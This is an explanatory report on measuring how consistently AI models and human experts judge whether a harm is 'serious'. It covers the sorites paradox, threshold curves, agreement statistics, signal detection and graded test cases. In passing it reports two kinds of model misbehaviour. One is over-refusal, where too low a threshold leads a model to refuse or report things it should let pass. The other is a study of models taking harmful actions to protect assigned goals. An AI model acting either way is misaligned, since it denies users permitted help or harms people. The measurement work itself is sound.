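# How consistently AI models judge whether a harm is serious

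## What a severity threshold is and how consistency is measured

A severity threshold is the point on a scale of harm above which people apply a word such as "serious", "severe" or "significant". AI developers and lawmakers use these words in their rules, and a language model often has to decide whether they apply to a particular case. For example, a man might ask a chatbot about his heart medicine, follow its bad advice, spend a week in hospital and recover fully. Two doctors who know all the facts of the case might still disagree about whether the harm was serious. One might call it serious because he spent a week in hospital, while the other might disagree because he has no lasting injury.

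According to Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, a case is borderline when it stays unclear whether a word applies, however much one learns. Knowing a man's height to the millimetre doesn't settle whether he is tall, and reading his hospital notes won't settle whether a week's stay was serious harm. Such cases make a model hard to test. If it calls the same borderline case "serious" on Monday and "not serious" on Tuesday, the inconsistency is a fault, though neither answer is wrong by itself. Disagreement between two models about that case may not be a fault in either.

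### Why "serious" has no exact edge

If the man's 168 hours in hospital were a serious harm, 167 hours would be too, because one hour can't make the difference. Repeating this step 168 times leads to the conclusion that the harm would be serious even if he had never gone to hospital. The same reasoning also works in reverse, starting with a night of nausea that is plainly minor and concluding, through small increases, that a year in intensive care is minor too. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap. In the ancient version, which historians usually credit to Eubulides in the fourth century BC, one grain of wheat isn't a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap.

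The argument has three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). The cases must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ so little that the word seems to fit both or neither. The word must clearly fit at one end of the series and clearly not fit at the other. Length of stay meets all three conditions, as long as the illness and everything else about the patient stay the same.

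*Vagueness and the Connectives* (Holliday, 2024) uses the word "young" to illustrate three claims that each look obvious but cannot all be true in classical logic. The claims are that a person who has lived for one second is young, that a person who has lived for three billion seconds (about 95 years) is not, and that there is no exact second at which a person stops being young.

Philosophers disagree about how to treat borderline cases of a vague word like "serious". Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that an exact cutoff exists but that nobody can find out where it is. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, so sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. Degree theorists allow sentences to be partly true, so "the harm was serious" could be 0.6 true.

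Someone testing a model doesn't have to decide which theory is right. Williamson's view implies that borderline cases have correct answers that a judge can reach only by luck and a tester can't know, while the supervaluationist view implies that they have no correct answers. On either view, the tester should expect disagreement in the middle of the series and treat disagreement at the ends as error. A model that calls a stubbed toe a serious harm, or permanent paralysis a minor one, is wrong under every acceptable way of drawing the threshold.

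On the supervaluationist view, a judge can also make mistakes about borderline cases. Suppose a model calls the week in hospital "not serious" but calls a three-day stay, for the same illness in the same patient, "serious". The first answer is defensible, and the second may be too on its own, but the two together are not, because no single threshold puts the shorter stay above it and the longer one below. A tester can therefore find real mistakes by comparing pairs of borderline cases, without claiming to know the right answer to either.

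The term "clear case" is also vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as higher-order vagueness, since there seems to be no more reason to expect a sharp border between clear and borderline cases than between serious and minor ones. The tester has to set the border between clear and borderline cases by a rule, such as treating a case as clear only if every member of a panel gives the same verdict, and admit that the rule is a convention.

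The order of the questions can matter too. According to the philosopher Diana Raffman, a speaker who goes through a sorites series one step at a time switches at some point from one word to the other, and would then also reclassify the last few cases before the switch. Her account is about people and may not apply to language models. But if a tester puts a whole series to a model in one conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its context, and the point where it switches may depend on where the series started. Testers can avoid this by putting each case in a separate conversation.

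The blur in the middle can be measured. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) analysed native English speakers' ratings of four vague time expressions, including "just" and "recently". Participants read, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago and rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" fitted. The survey covered six kinds of event and seven lengths of time, with 100 people for each event, and produced 16,800 ratings. The researchers rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and fitted smooth probability curves to them. The curves depended heavily on the event. The parameter that sets the time scale was about 16 hours for brushing one's teeth and about four and a half years for a marriage.

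Severity words probably behave similarly, with the share of people who would call a harm serious rising gradually from almost none to almost all as the harm gets worse. An average rating of 0.5 can mean that everyone half agrees, or that half the people agree completely and the rest not at all. These are quite different situations for someone who has to enforce a rule.

### Where models meet such words

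*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It states that Claude should not take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even on request. It also tells Claude to lean towards a business customer's instructions when they conflict with what that customer's users want, unless this would do, among other things, significant harm to third parties. Most readers would guess that "significant" is a lower bar than "severe", but Claude has to judge how much lower.

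OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), has red-line principles under which nobody should ever use its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 revision with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged. OpenAI's examples of such harms begin with crimes against humanity, which are easy to classify. Many of the examples added in the 2026 revision also come from the ends of the sorites series. Mowshowitz complains that their answers are overdetermined, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what to do in a hard case.

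Rules for users contain the same kind of word. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude since November 12, 2026. The possible victim is a model rather than a person, but the drafting problem is the same. Anthropic exempts ordinary frustration and dark fiction, and reserves the rule for extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Whoever enforces the policy has to judge the cases in between.

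Lawmakers also use severity thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, an incident can count as serious, and therefore reportable, if it leads to "serious harm to a person's health", so the definition is partly circular. OpenAI also has to judge how serious a potential harm is when it considers referring a user to the police.

### Ranking, threshold location and noise

A judge's verdicts can look inconsistent for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. The judge can be a human expert or an LLM judge, which is a large language model prompted to rate or classify a case or another model's output.

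The ranking may be off. A judge's ranking is the order in which it places cases from least to most severe, wherever it then draws the line. The threshold location may be off: this is the severity at which the judge says "serious" half the time. Or there may be noise, meaning random variation from one run to the next. If s is the severity of a case, a simple model of a judge is

P("serious") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)/σ))

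where t is the threshold location and σ the amount of noise. At s = t the probability is exactly one half. With a very small σ the curve is almost a step, and the judge nearly always gives the same answer to the same case. With a large σ it is a gentle slope, and many cases around t could go either way. The ranking enters through s, the severity that the judge itself assigns to each case.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Ten cases are numbered by severity, from 1 (mildest) to 10 (worst). Judge A always calls cases 6 to 10 "serious" and never calls the others serious. Three other judges each agree with A on 80% of verdicts.

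| Judge | Cases it calls "serious" | Agreement with A | What differs from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8, 9 and 10 | 80% | Threshold location |
| C | 8, 9 and 10 always; 4 to 7 on a coin toss | 80% on average | Noise |
| D | 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | 80% | Ranking |

Judge B ranks the cases in order of severity but has a stricter standard for calling a case "serious". A clearer definition or a different cutoff might bring B into line with A. Neither would help Judge C much, because its uncertain cases are centred on A's threshold. C needs a larger change, such as a finer scale or a rule for close calls. Judge D is the most worrying. It labels cases "serious" exactly as often as A does and gives the same answer each time, but it has ranked a mild case above a fairly bad one, and moving the threshold won't fix that.

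The agreement figure alone doesn't distinguish B, C and D. A tester can identify C by running each case several times, and B by counting how often each judge says "serious", which is 30% of the time for B and 50% for A. To identify D, the tester has to compare how the judges rank the cases, for instance by asking which of two harms is worse.

The ranking of real harms is open to dispute. Anthropic lists several factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One harm can be worse than another on some factors and less bad on others. For example, it is debatable whether a frightening week in hospital with full recovery is worse than the painless but permanent loss of the sense of smell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel from colour: when two reddish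 patches differ in hue or brightness, it may be impossible to say which is redder. A strict ranking exists only where cases differ along one dimension, or where one case is worse in every respect. Some apparent ranking errors also occur because one judge rates what happened to the patient and the other rates what could have happened.

### Consistent and still wrong

Self-consistency is how often one judge gives the same verdict on the same case across repeated runs or rewordings. Cross-judge agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same case. Neither measures whether the verdicts are correct. A model that answers "not serious" to everything, including deaths, has perfect self-consistency, and two models trained on similar text may agree often because they share a blind spot.

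A model can apply a severity threshold consistently even though the threshold is too high, so that harm gets through, or too low, so that the model refuses or reports things it should have let pass. Anthropic explicitly tells Claude not to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. Checking whether a consistent threshold is in the right place requires a standard from outside the model, usually expert judgments, but experts also disagree.

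Consistency is still worth measuring first, because if a model consistently applies the wrong threshold, people can predict and correct its errors. An inconsistent model treats people with identical cases differently. Inconsistency also limits accuracy. If a model reverses its judgment on a fifth of the clear cases on a second run, it was wrong about each of those cases at least once.

### Measuring agreement

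The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is very misleading when one verdict is rare, as "serious" usually is in everyday traffic. Two judges who almost always say "not serious" will agree on nearly every case, even if neither has read the cases.

Chance-corrected measures try to remove this free agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for two judges who sort cases into categories:

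kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall rates of "serious" and "not serious". Kappa is 1 when the judges agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two judges rate 100 cases. Both say "not serious" on 96 of them. Each judge alone says "serious" on two of the other four. They agree on 96% of cases, which sounds excellent. But each says "serious" 2% of the time, so by chance alone they would both say "not serious" on 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of cases and both say "serious" on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%. Chance agreement is therefore 96.08%, a little more than they achieved, and

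kappa = (0.96 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ −0.02

In a different set of 100 cases, the two judges agree that 48 are serious and 48 are not. As before, each judge calls two cases serious that the other does not. Agreement is again 96%, but chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa is 0.92.

Statisticians have long argued about whether kappa is unfair to judges when one label is rare, because it can be low even when they agree on nearly every case. In this example the low kappa is fair, at least if the aim is to find serious harms. The judges agreed on 96 cases, but they flagged the other four between them and didn't agree on any of those. A better objection is that when so few cases are flagged, changing one or two judgments can change kappa a lot. If both judges had called two of those four cases serious and disagreed on the other two, agreement would have risen only from 96% to 98%, but kappa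 would have risen from −0.02 to 0.66.

A simple precaution is to report agreement on each label separately. Agreement on "serious" is the proportion of both judges' "serious" verdicts that the other judge matched. In the first example, that is 0 out of 4, while agreement on "not serious" is 192 out of 196, or 98%. Another precaution is to test on a set with many severe and borderline cases, though kappa then describes agreement on that set and not on the cases the model will handle in use. Comparing kappas from two studies makes little sense when their proportions of serious cases were very different.

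Kappa cannot distinguish the three kinds of failure either. Judges B, C and D in the table all have a kappa of 0.6 with Judge A (for C, over many runs).

Krippendorff's alpha, developed by the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, and when judges skip some cases. On an ordered scale, it can count "minor" against "severe" as a bigger disagreement than "moderate" against "severe". Alpha has the same problem with rare labels, and is also about −0.02 on the 96% example.

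When judges give numbers, such as severity scores from 1 to 10, researchers often measure consistency with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from differences between judges or noise. The ICC has several versions, and which one is used matters a lot for thresholds. Suppose one judge scores five cases 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same cases 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The "consistency" version leaves out constant gaps between judges, so it gives a perfect 1. The "absolute agreement" version includes them and gives 0.56. If a score of 5 or more means "serious", the first judge will flag one of the five cases and the second will flag three.

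## Building graded cases and locating a model's threshold

Cases with undisputed answers reveal very little about where a model's threshold lies. One model might call only death and permanent injury serious, while another calls any hospital visit serious. Both will give the right answer for a stubbed toe and for permanent paralysis. To tell them apart, a tester needs cases that rise in small steps from plainly minor to plainly serious, so that each model's verdict changes somewhere along the way.

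### Building a ladder

The simplest way to build a graded set is to write one scenario and change one feature at a time. The case of the man who followed a chatbot's bad advice about his heart medicine can yield five such sets, or ladders.

| Dimension | Low rung | Middle rung | High rung | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Palpitations | Fainting | Cardiac arrest | Full recovery within a week |
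| Duration | One night in hospital | One week | Three months | Illness, full recovery |
| Reversibility | Full recovery | Tires easily for life | Can't climb stairs again | One week in hospital |
| Number of people | 1 | 30 | 1,000 | Each has a week in hospital and recovers |
| Probability | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | The possible harm is a week in hospital |

Every case should state the facts that stay the same, or the judge will fill them in. A three-month hospital stay suggests a worse illness than a one-night stay, so cases meant to vary only duration will also vary magnitude unless they say the illness is the same. Numbers of people and probabilities usually work better when they increase by ratios (1, 3, 10, 30) than by equal steps, because a second victim probably matters more than a 102nd.

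Ready-made severity scales exist, but they are coarse. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), experienced clinicians graded wrong medical decisions in 61 cases with a World Health Organization scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Such a scale is good for anchoring the ends of a series of graded cases, but it can't locate a threshold precisely. Its "severe" class alone covers major treatment, shortened life expectancy and lasting loss of function.

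The cases on a one-dimensional ladder have an obvious order, but the order doesn't show how far apart they are, or where a case from the duration ladder belongs among cases from the reversibility ladder. People can settle both questions by comparing cases in pairs. *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark that makes models choose between safety and business goals, has usable instructions for this. Participants read two options, rated which was more harmful on a seven-point scale with "equally harmful or unharmful" in the middle, and explained why. People can compare two harms without deciding what "serious" means, so those with very different thresholds can help build the same ladder.

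The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method, turns the comparisons into a scale. It gives each case a severity score v such that

P(people judge case i worse than case j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v_i − v_j)))

If 73% of people judge one case worse than another, the two are one unit apart, and if 88% do, they are two units apart. If everyone picks the same case, the formula gives no finite distance, so neighbouring cases have to be close enough that people sometimes disagree about which is worse.

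Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, fitted this model to comparisons of harmful actions. A single scale matched the direction of 98% of the pairs, which is encouraging for ranking different kinds of harm together. The comparisons came from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rather than from people. That suited the paper's purpose, but a test of consistency would be circular if the model being tested also supplied the comparisons, because even a strange ranking would look orderly on a scale built from it.

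A Bradley–Terry scale also has no absolute zero, because adding 3 to every score leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The comparisons give a ranking of the cases and the distances between them, but no threshold, so the tester also needs verdicts on whether cases are serious.

### Fitting the curve

The tester asks the model about each case many times, in a new conversation each time, and records the share of runs in which it answers "serious". The next step is to fit a curve to the shares:

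P(serious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − θ)/s))

This is the earlier model of a judge, where θ (theta) is the threshold location and s is the noise, which sets the width of the uncertain zone. But the case's level on the ladder, x, now comes from people's comparisons instead of the judge's own estimate. The share rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 × s levels.

Researchers have already used this procedure to test AI models' vision. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models viewed patterns of varying contrast ten times each and answered only yes or no. The researchers fitted a similar S-shaped curve to the share of yeses and took the 50% point as the threshold. Ten runs per case is rather few, because if the true share is 50%, anything from two to eight yeses would be unsurprising. With 60 runs, the standard error falls to about 6 percentage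 points.

Suppose a model judges the same ten-rung ladder in a consumer health app (context A) and in a hospital's internal tool (context B). The fitted threshold is 5.0 in A and 6.5 in B, and s is 0.8 in both. These are the shares of "serious" verdicts that the two curves predict:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 1% | 2% | 8% | 22% | 50% | 78% | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
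| Context B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 13% | 35% | 65% | 87% | 96% | 99% |

At level 6, the model answers "serious" about 78% of the time in A and 35% in B. In both contexts a worse case always gets at least as many "serious" verdicts, so the model's ranking hasn't changed. If the tester had used only the obvious cases, at levels 1, 2, 9 and 10, the model would have scored 99.0% in A and 98.5% in B, and the tester would probably have concluded that context made no difference.

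Cases near the threshold are also much more informative. By the usual statistical measure, one run at level 5 in context A gives as much information about θ as about 38 runs at level 9. The best cases for estimating s are those the model calls serious about 8% or 92% of the time, which are levels 3 and 7 in A. The tester doesn't know these levels in advance, so it makes sense to run a few evenly spaced cases first and then write more where the verdict changes. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design for visual tasks, with extra test images near the boundary. The dense part of the ladder has to cover the thresholds in every context being compared, here roughly levels 3 to 8. A few cases at the ends still help catch outright errors.

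Repeating a case is useful only if the model's answers can vary. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, nearly every share of "yes" answers will be 0% or 100%. The tester can then tell only that θ lies between two neighbouring rungs, and can't estimate s. It is better to test at the temperature the model will run at in use. If the model's next-word probabilities are available, the tester can read the probability of "yes" directly, much as Jaipersaud and Creager did with answer labels.

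### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the same two things. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to language models. An observer receives evidence that is noisy, and reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a criterion. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how far apart the evidence for signal and non-signal cases lies, and the criterion c is where the observer draws the line. If H is the share of serious cases that a model calls serious, and F the share of non-serious cases that it calls serious, then

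d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say "serious".

In the ladder example, suppose the level 7 cases count as serious and the level 4 cases as not serious. In context A, the model has 92% hits and 22% false alarms, which gives d′ = 2.2 and c = −0.3. In context B, it has 65% hits and 4% false alarms, which gives d′ = 2.1 and c = 0.7. Discrimination (d′) is practically the same in both contexts, but the criterion (c) is one unit higher in context B.

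This distinction matters in practice because a model can miss a harm for either reason. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model flagged only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings (27%) and none of the other 28. Its d′ was 1.52, so it could tell the two groups apart reasonably well, but its criterion was very strict, at 1.35. Zhou then altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with fear, and the model flagged 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. Its criterion fell by 1.5 and its d′ fell by 0.5, which implies that it also flagged about 10 of the other 28. The baseline d′ is less certain than it looks because z is infinite when the false-alarm rate is zero, so Zhou had to apply a standard correction to calculate it.

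System prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, also seem to affect the criterion more than discrimination. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, at three levels of clarity. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in the criterion for refusing and 8% of the variation in d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The study measured refusals, not severity verdicts, and the three proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered only 28 to 30 requests each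 for this analysis.

Signal detection is hard to apply to severity because someone must first label every case as serious or not, and borderline cases have no agreed label. The criterion also depends on the mix of cases, so criteria from different benchmarks are not comparable, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. To solve this, they fitted the same S-shaped curve to 44 models' answers on a fixed scale of evidence, with questions such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had thresholds on opposite sides of the correct boundary, at +2.2 and −1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3. A severity ladder has no computed correct boundary, but it allows the same comparison between models or contexts because every θ is on the same scale.

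### Preference shift, flip rate and boundary mass

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how context changes models' choices in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The altered versions mention further crimes the killing could prevent, describe the hostages' screams, or replace the hostages with "your family". The researchers tested 22 models in November 2025 on 302 base dilemmas and 585 altered versions. Each model answered each version 60 times, ten for every combination of three question formats and two answer orders.

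The study used three measures. The preference shift is the change in the probability that the model chooses the rule-breaking action. The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the more likely choice reverses. Boundary mass is the share of base dilemmas in which that probability was already close to one half, for example between 40% and 60%.

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. How strictly a model kept to the rules in the base dilemmas did not predict how far it moved. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found similar shifts of 8 to 12 points. People moved most when the victim was someone close to them, while for most models the largest shift came when the text spelled out the good consequences.

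The flip rate is hard to interpret without the boundary mass. If a model's true share on a case is 50%, two batches of runs in the same context will give opposite majorities about half the time, so a set of such cases would have a flip rate near 50% even if context had no effect. Testers can measure this baseline flip rate by running the base context twice and reporting how many verdicts flip.

When the threshold moves, only the cases between its old and new positions flip. In the ladder example, the cases from level 5.0 to level 6.5 flip between contexts A and B. Testing four cases at levels 1, 2, 9 and 10 would give a flip rate of zero and an average preference shift of under 2 points. Testing the same model in the same contexts with cases at levels 5.2, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4 would give a flip rate of 100% and an average shift of 41 points. Both measures depend on which cases the tester picks,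 but the difference in θ stays at 1.5 levels as long as there are enough cases near the boundary to estimate it.

Sauter and Schirmer's results fit this account. Models with a larger share of dilemmas near the boundary generally reversed their choices more often. The smallest models, with under 10 billion parameters, had about 17% of their base dilemmas in the 40–60% band, compared with 6.5% for the largest. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were exceptions. They had few dilemmas near the boundary but still reversed many of their choices, so indecision can't explain those reversals.

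Two features of the design could distort the numbers. When a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in a given format, the researchers recorded a probability of one half, which makes a refusal look like indecision. This probably matters little for most models, which rarely refused. The study also had no control versions with irrelevant details added, so part of the shift may come from adding any text at all.

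### Yes/no questions or graded scales

A severity rule ends in a yes or a no, so a yes/no question tests it most directly, but the answer also reflects any bias the model has towards a particular word or position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these influences using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models, asking each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of this was a bias towards the word "no", and the rest was towards the answer printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, appeared almost unbiased on this test, but with neutral labels such as A and B it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, which meant approving when asked whether it approved and opposing when asked whether it opposed. Numerical ratings varied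 much less across equivalent wordings, with a typical spread of 0.14.

Dong and colleagues found something similar when they reversed their question and asked whether using the tool was a mistake. In four of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for answering "no". A tester can reduce this problem by asking "Is this harm serious?" in half the runs and "Does this harm fall short of serious?" in the other half, and by swapping the order of the answers equally often for each wording. This may not remove the problem entirely, as Huang's result for Luna shows.

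Graded scales also have problems. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, January 2026) compared three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six models used each scale to score 150 items from six benchmarks. The researchers measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score using the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation.

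| Benchmark | What raters judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

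The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its lead over 0–100 was small, and each benchmark had only 25 items, so the choice of task matters more than the choice of scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared numeric ranges rather than coarse and fine scales. It did not include a yes/no format.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for toxicity and sentiment and reached a different conclusion. Finer scales did slightly better. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for 0–1 and 0–100, against 0.55 for 1–7 and −3 to 3. Here the two coarser scales used whole numbers, so the results may not conflict. Letting a judge make fine distinctions may help, whatever the top number is. Neither study explains why 0–10 should be worse than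 both 0–5 and 0–100.

A rating scale with more points adds less precision than it seems to. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models score about 15,000 chatbot answers in several formats. On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Their scores were spread about as widely as if they had used 7 to 12 levels equally often. The models gave one answer per item. The researchers note that repeated sampling would make even yes/no verdicts effectively continuous, and the fitted curve relies on this.

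Cutoffs do not carry over from one scale to another, so a tester can't assume that 7 out of 10 means the same as 70 out of 100. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing only the range of numbers lowered a benchmark score by as much as 7.5 points, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the scale alone could shift average ratings by up to 0.93 points out of seven. Graded scores are most useful for checking how a model ranks cases. The tester can also apply any cutoff afterwards, so one set of scores shows what many thresholds would do. To locate the threshold that a system will actually apply, the tester should use that system's exact format.

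### When the curve doesn't fit

Fitting software will return a θ and an s for almost any data, so the tester should plot the raw shares first. A model might rate the harm "serious" in 60% of runs at level 5, 40% at level 6 and 85% at level 7. A dip like this is probably chance with ten runs per case, but probably not with 100. The tester can then rewrite the level 6 case with the same facts in different words. If the dip disappears, the original wording caused it. If it stays, the model ranks that case differently from the people who built the ladder.

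Some curves are nearly flat, or jump once and then level off. Dong and colleagues could locate the criterion reasonably well in 21 models that answered without reasoning. Most of these jumped between two neighbouring levels of evidence, and none reliably said yes more often when the evidence for acting became stronger. In nine of the 21 the share of yeses never reached one half, so the "threshold" was a point on the fitted curve that the data never reached. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives a more flexible formula from research on perception:

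P = γ + (1 − γ − κ) × F(x)

where F is the S-shaped curve, γ is the rate of "serious" verdicts on the mildest cases, and κ is the rate of "not serious" verdicts on the worst. With these two terms, occasional blunders on clear cases no longer make the uncertain zone look wider than it is. If a model's share levels off below 50%, it has no threshold location by this definition, and the tester should report that instead of a number.

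A model's numerical scores can cluster at a few values. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 Thai bar exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5, though its written reasons were coherent. Its average over a larger set was 5.03, a mark it practically never gave. For such a judge, moving a cutoff from 4 to 7 would change no verdicts, but moving it from 7 to 8 could change many. Other models cluster their scores near the middle of the scale, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes as a possible danger to patients when models do clinical scoring. On a severity scale, this would make the worst harms look moderate. Counting how often each score occurs will reveal both patterns.

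The hardest failure to detect is a model weighing dimensions differently from case to case. A model might reasonably set its threshold at a ten-day hospital stay when one patient is affected and a four-day stay when ten are. But if, for another medicine with equally bad effects, its threshold rises to 12 days when the number of patients goes from one to ten, it isn't weighing numbers and duration consistently. A tester can't detect this with ladders that vary only one dimension, so they also need a small grid that varies two together, repeated in several scenarios.

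The simplest hypothesis is that each dimension adds a fixed amount to the severity, whatever the level of the other. Jaipersaud and Creager tested a similar rule on how one model chose between protecting a goal and avoiding a harm. Adding the importance of the goal to the severity of the harm explained over half of the variation in conflicts not used to fit the rule. That is a fair result for such a simple rule, but it covers only one model and weighs a goal against a harm instead of combining two dimensions of harm. Departures from the rule are also not always mistakes. A second week in hospital may matter a lot if the patient recovers but hardly at all if he is paralysed for life.

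Sometimes the written scale causes the inconsistency. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades harmful answers on four levels that combine severity and likelihood. In the paper's summary of these levels, a harm is "negligible" if its likelihood is extremely low, and "high" if its worst-case severity is high. An extremely unlikely catastrophe fits both descriptions, so a model that switches between the two grades on such cases may be following the scale correctly each time.

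## How far experts agree on what counts as severe

Researchers use expert judgments to test a model's threshold for calling a harm severe, but published figures for agreement among experts range from no better than chance to perfect. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the experts judged and how the researchers measured agreement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

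*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers by four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. They first spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on other answers. Each then rated every answer alone, from 1 to 5, on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm.

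The intraclass correlation (ICC) for severity was 0.186, so less than a fifth of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Across the eight factors, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (whether an answer makes clear what an AI can't do) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha for severity was −0.001, about what chance would produce.

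The choice of answers to rate probably explains part of the low ICC. The psychiatrists' average severity scores were 3.94, 4.32 and 4.73, so most answers sat near one end of the scale and differed little in true severity. For example, if the raters' disagreements have a variance of 0.36 and the answers' true severity has a variance of 0.09, the ICC is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.20. If the same raters graded answers ranging from harmless to lethal, with a true variance of 1.44, the ICC would be 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.36) = 0.80. So the psychiatrists might still agree when harms differ greatly, as a stubbed toe and permanent paralysis do.

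Jafari and colleagues argue that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different clinical philosophies, and that more training wouldn't change this. Their best evidence comes from the grades on the boundaries factor. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. C said in an interview that an answer earned a high grade only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Even if each applied their own standard with perfect consistency, they would almost never agree.

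The interviews also showed broader differences among the experts. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold answer could count as a failure. Expert C gave the most weight to the user's culture and circumstances.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on most other topics. Averaged over all eight factors, their ratings differed from the group mean by 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Only hallucinations, at 0.602, produced more disagreement than suicidal thoughts. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it is only about 0.14 points.

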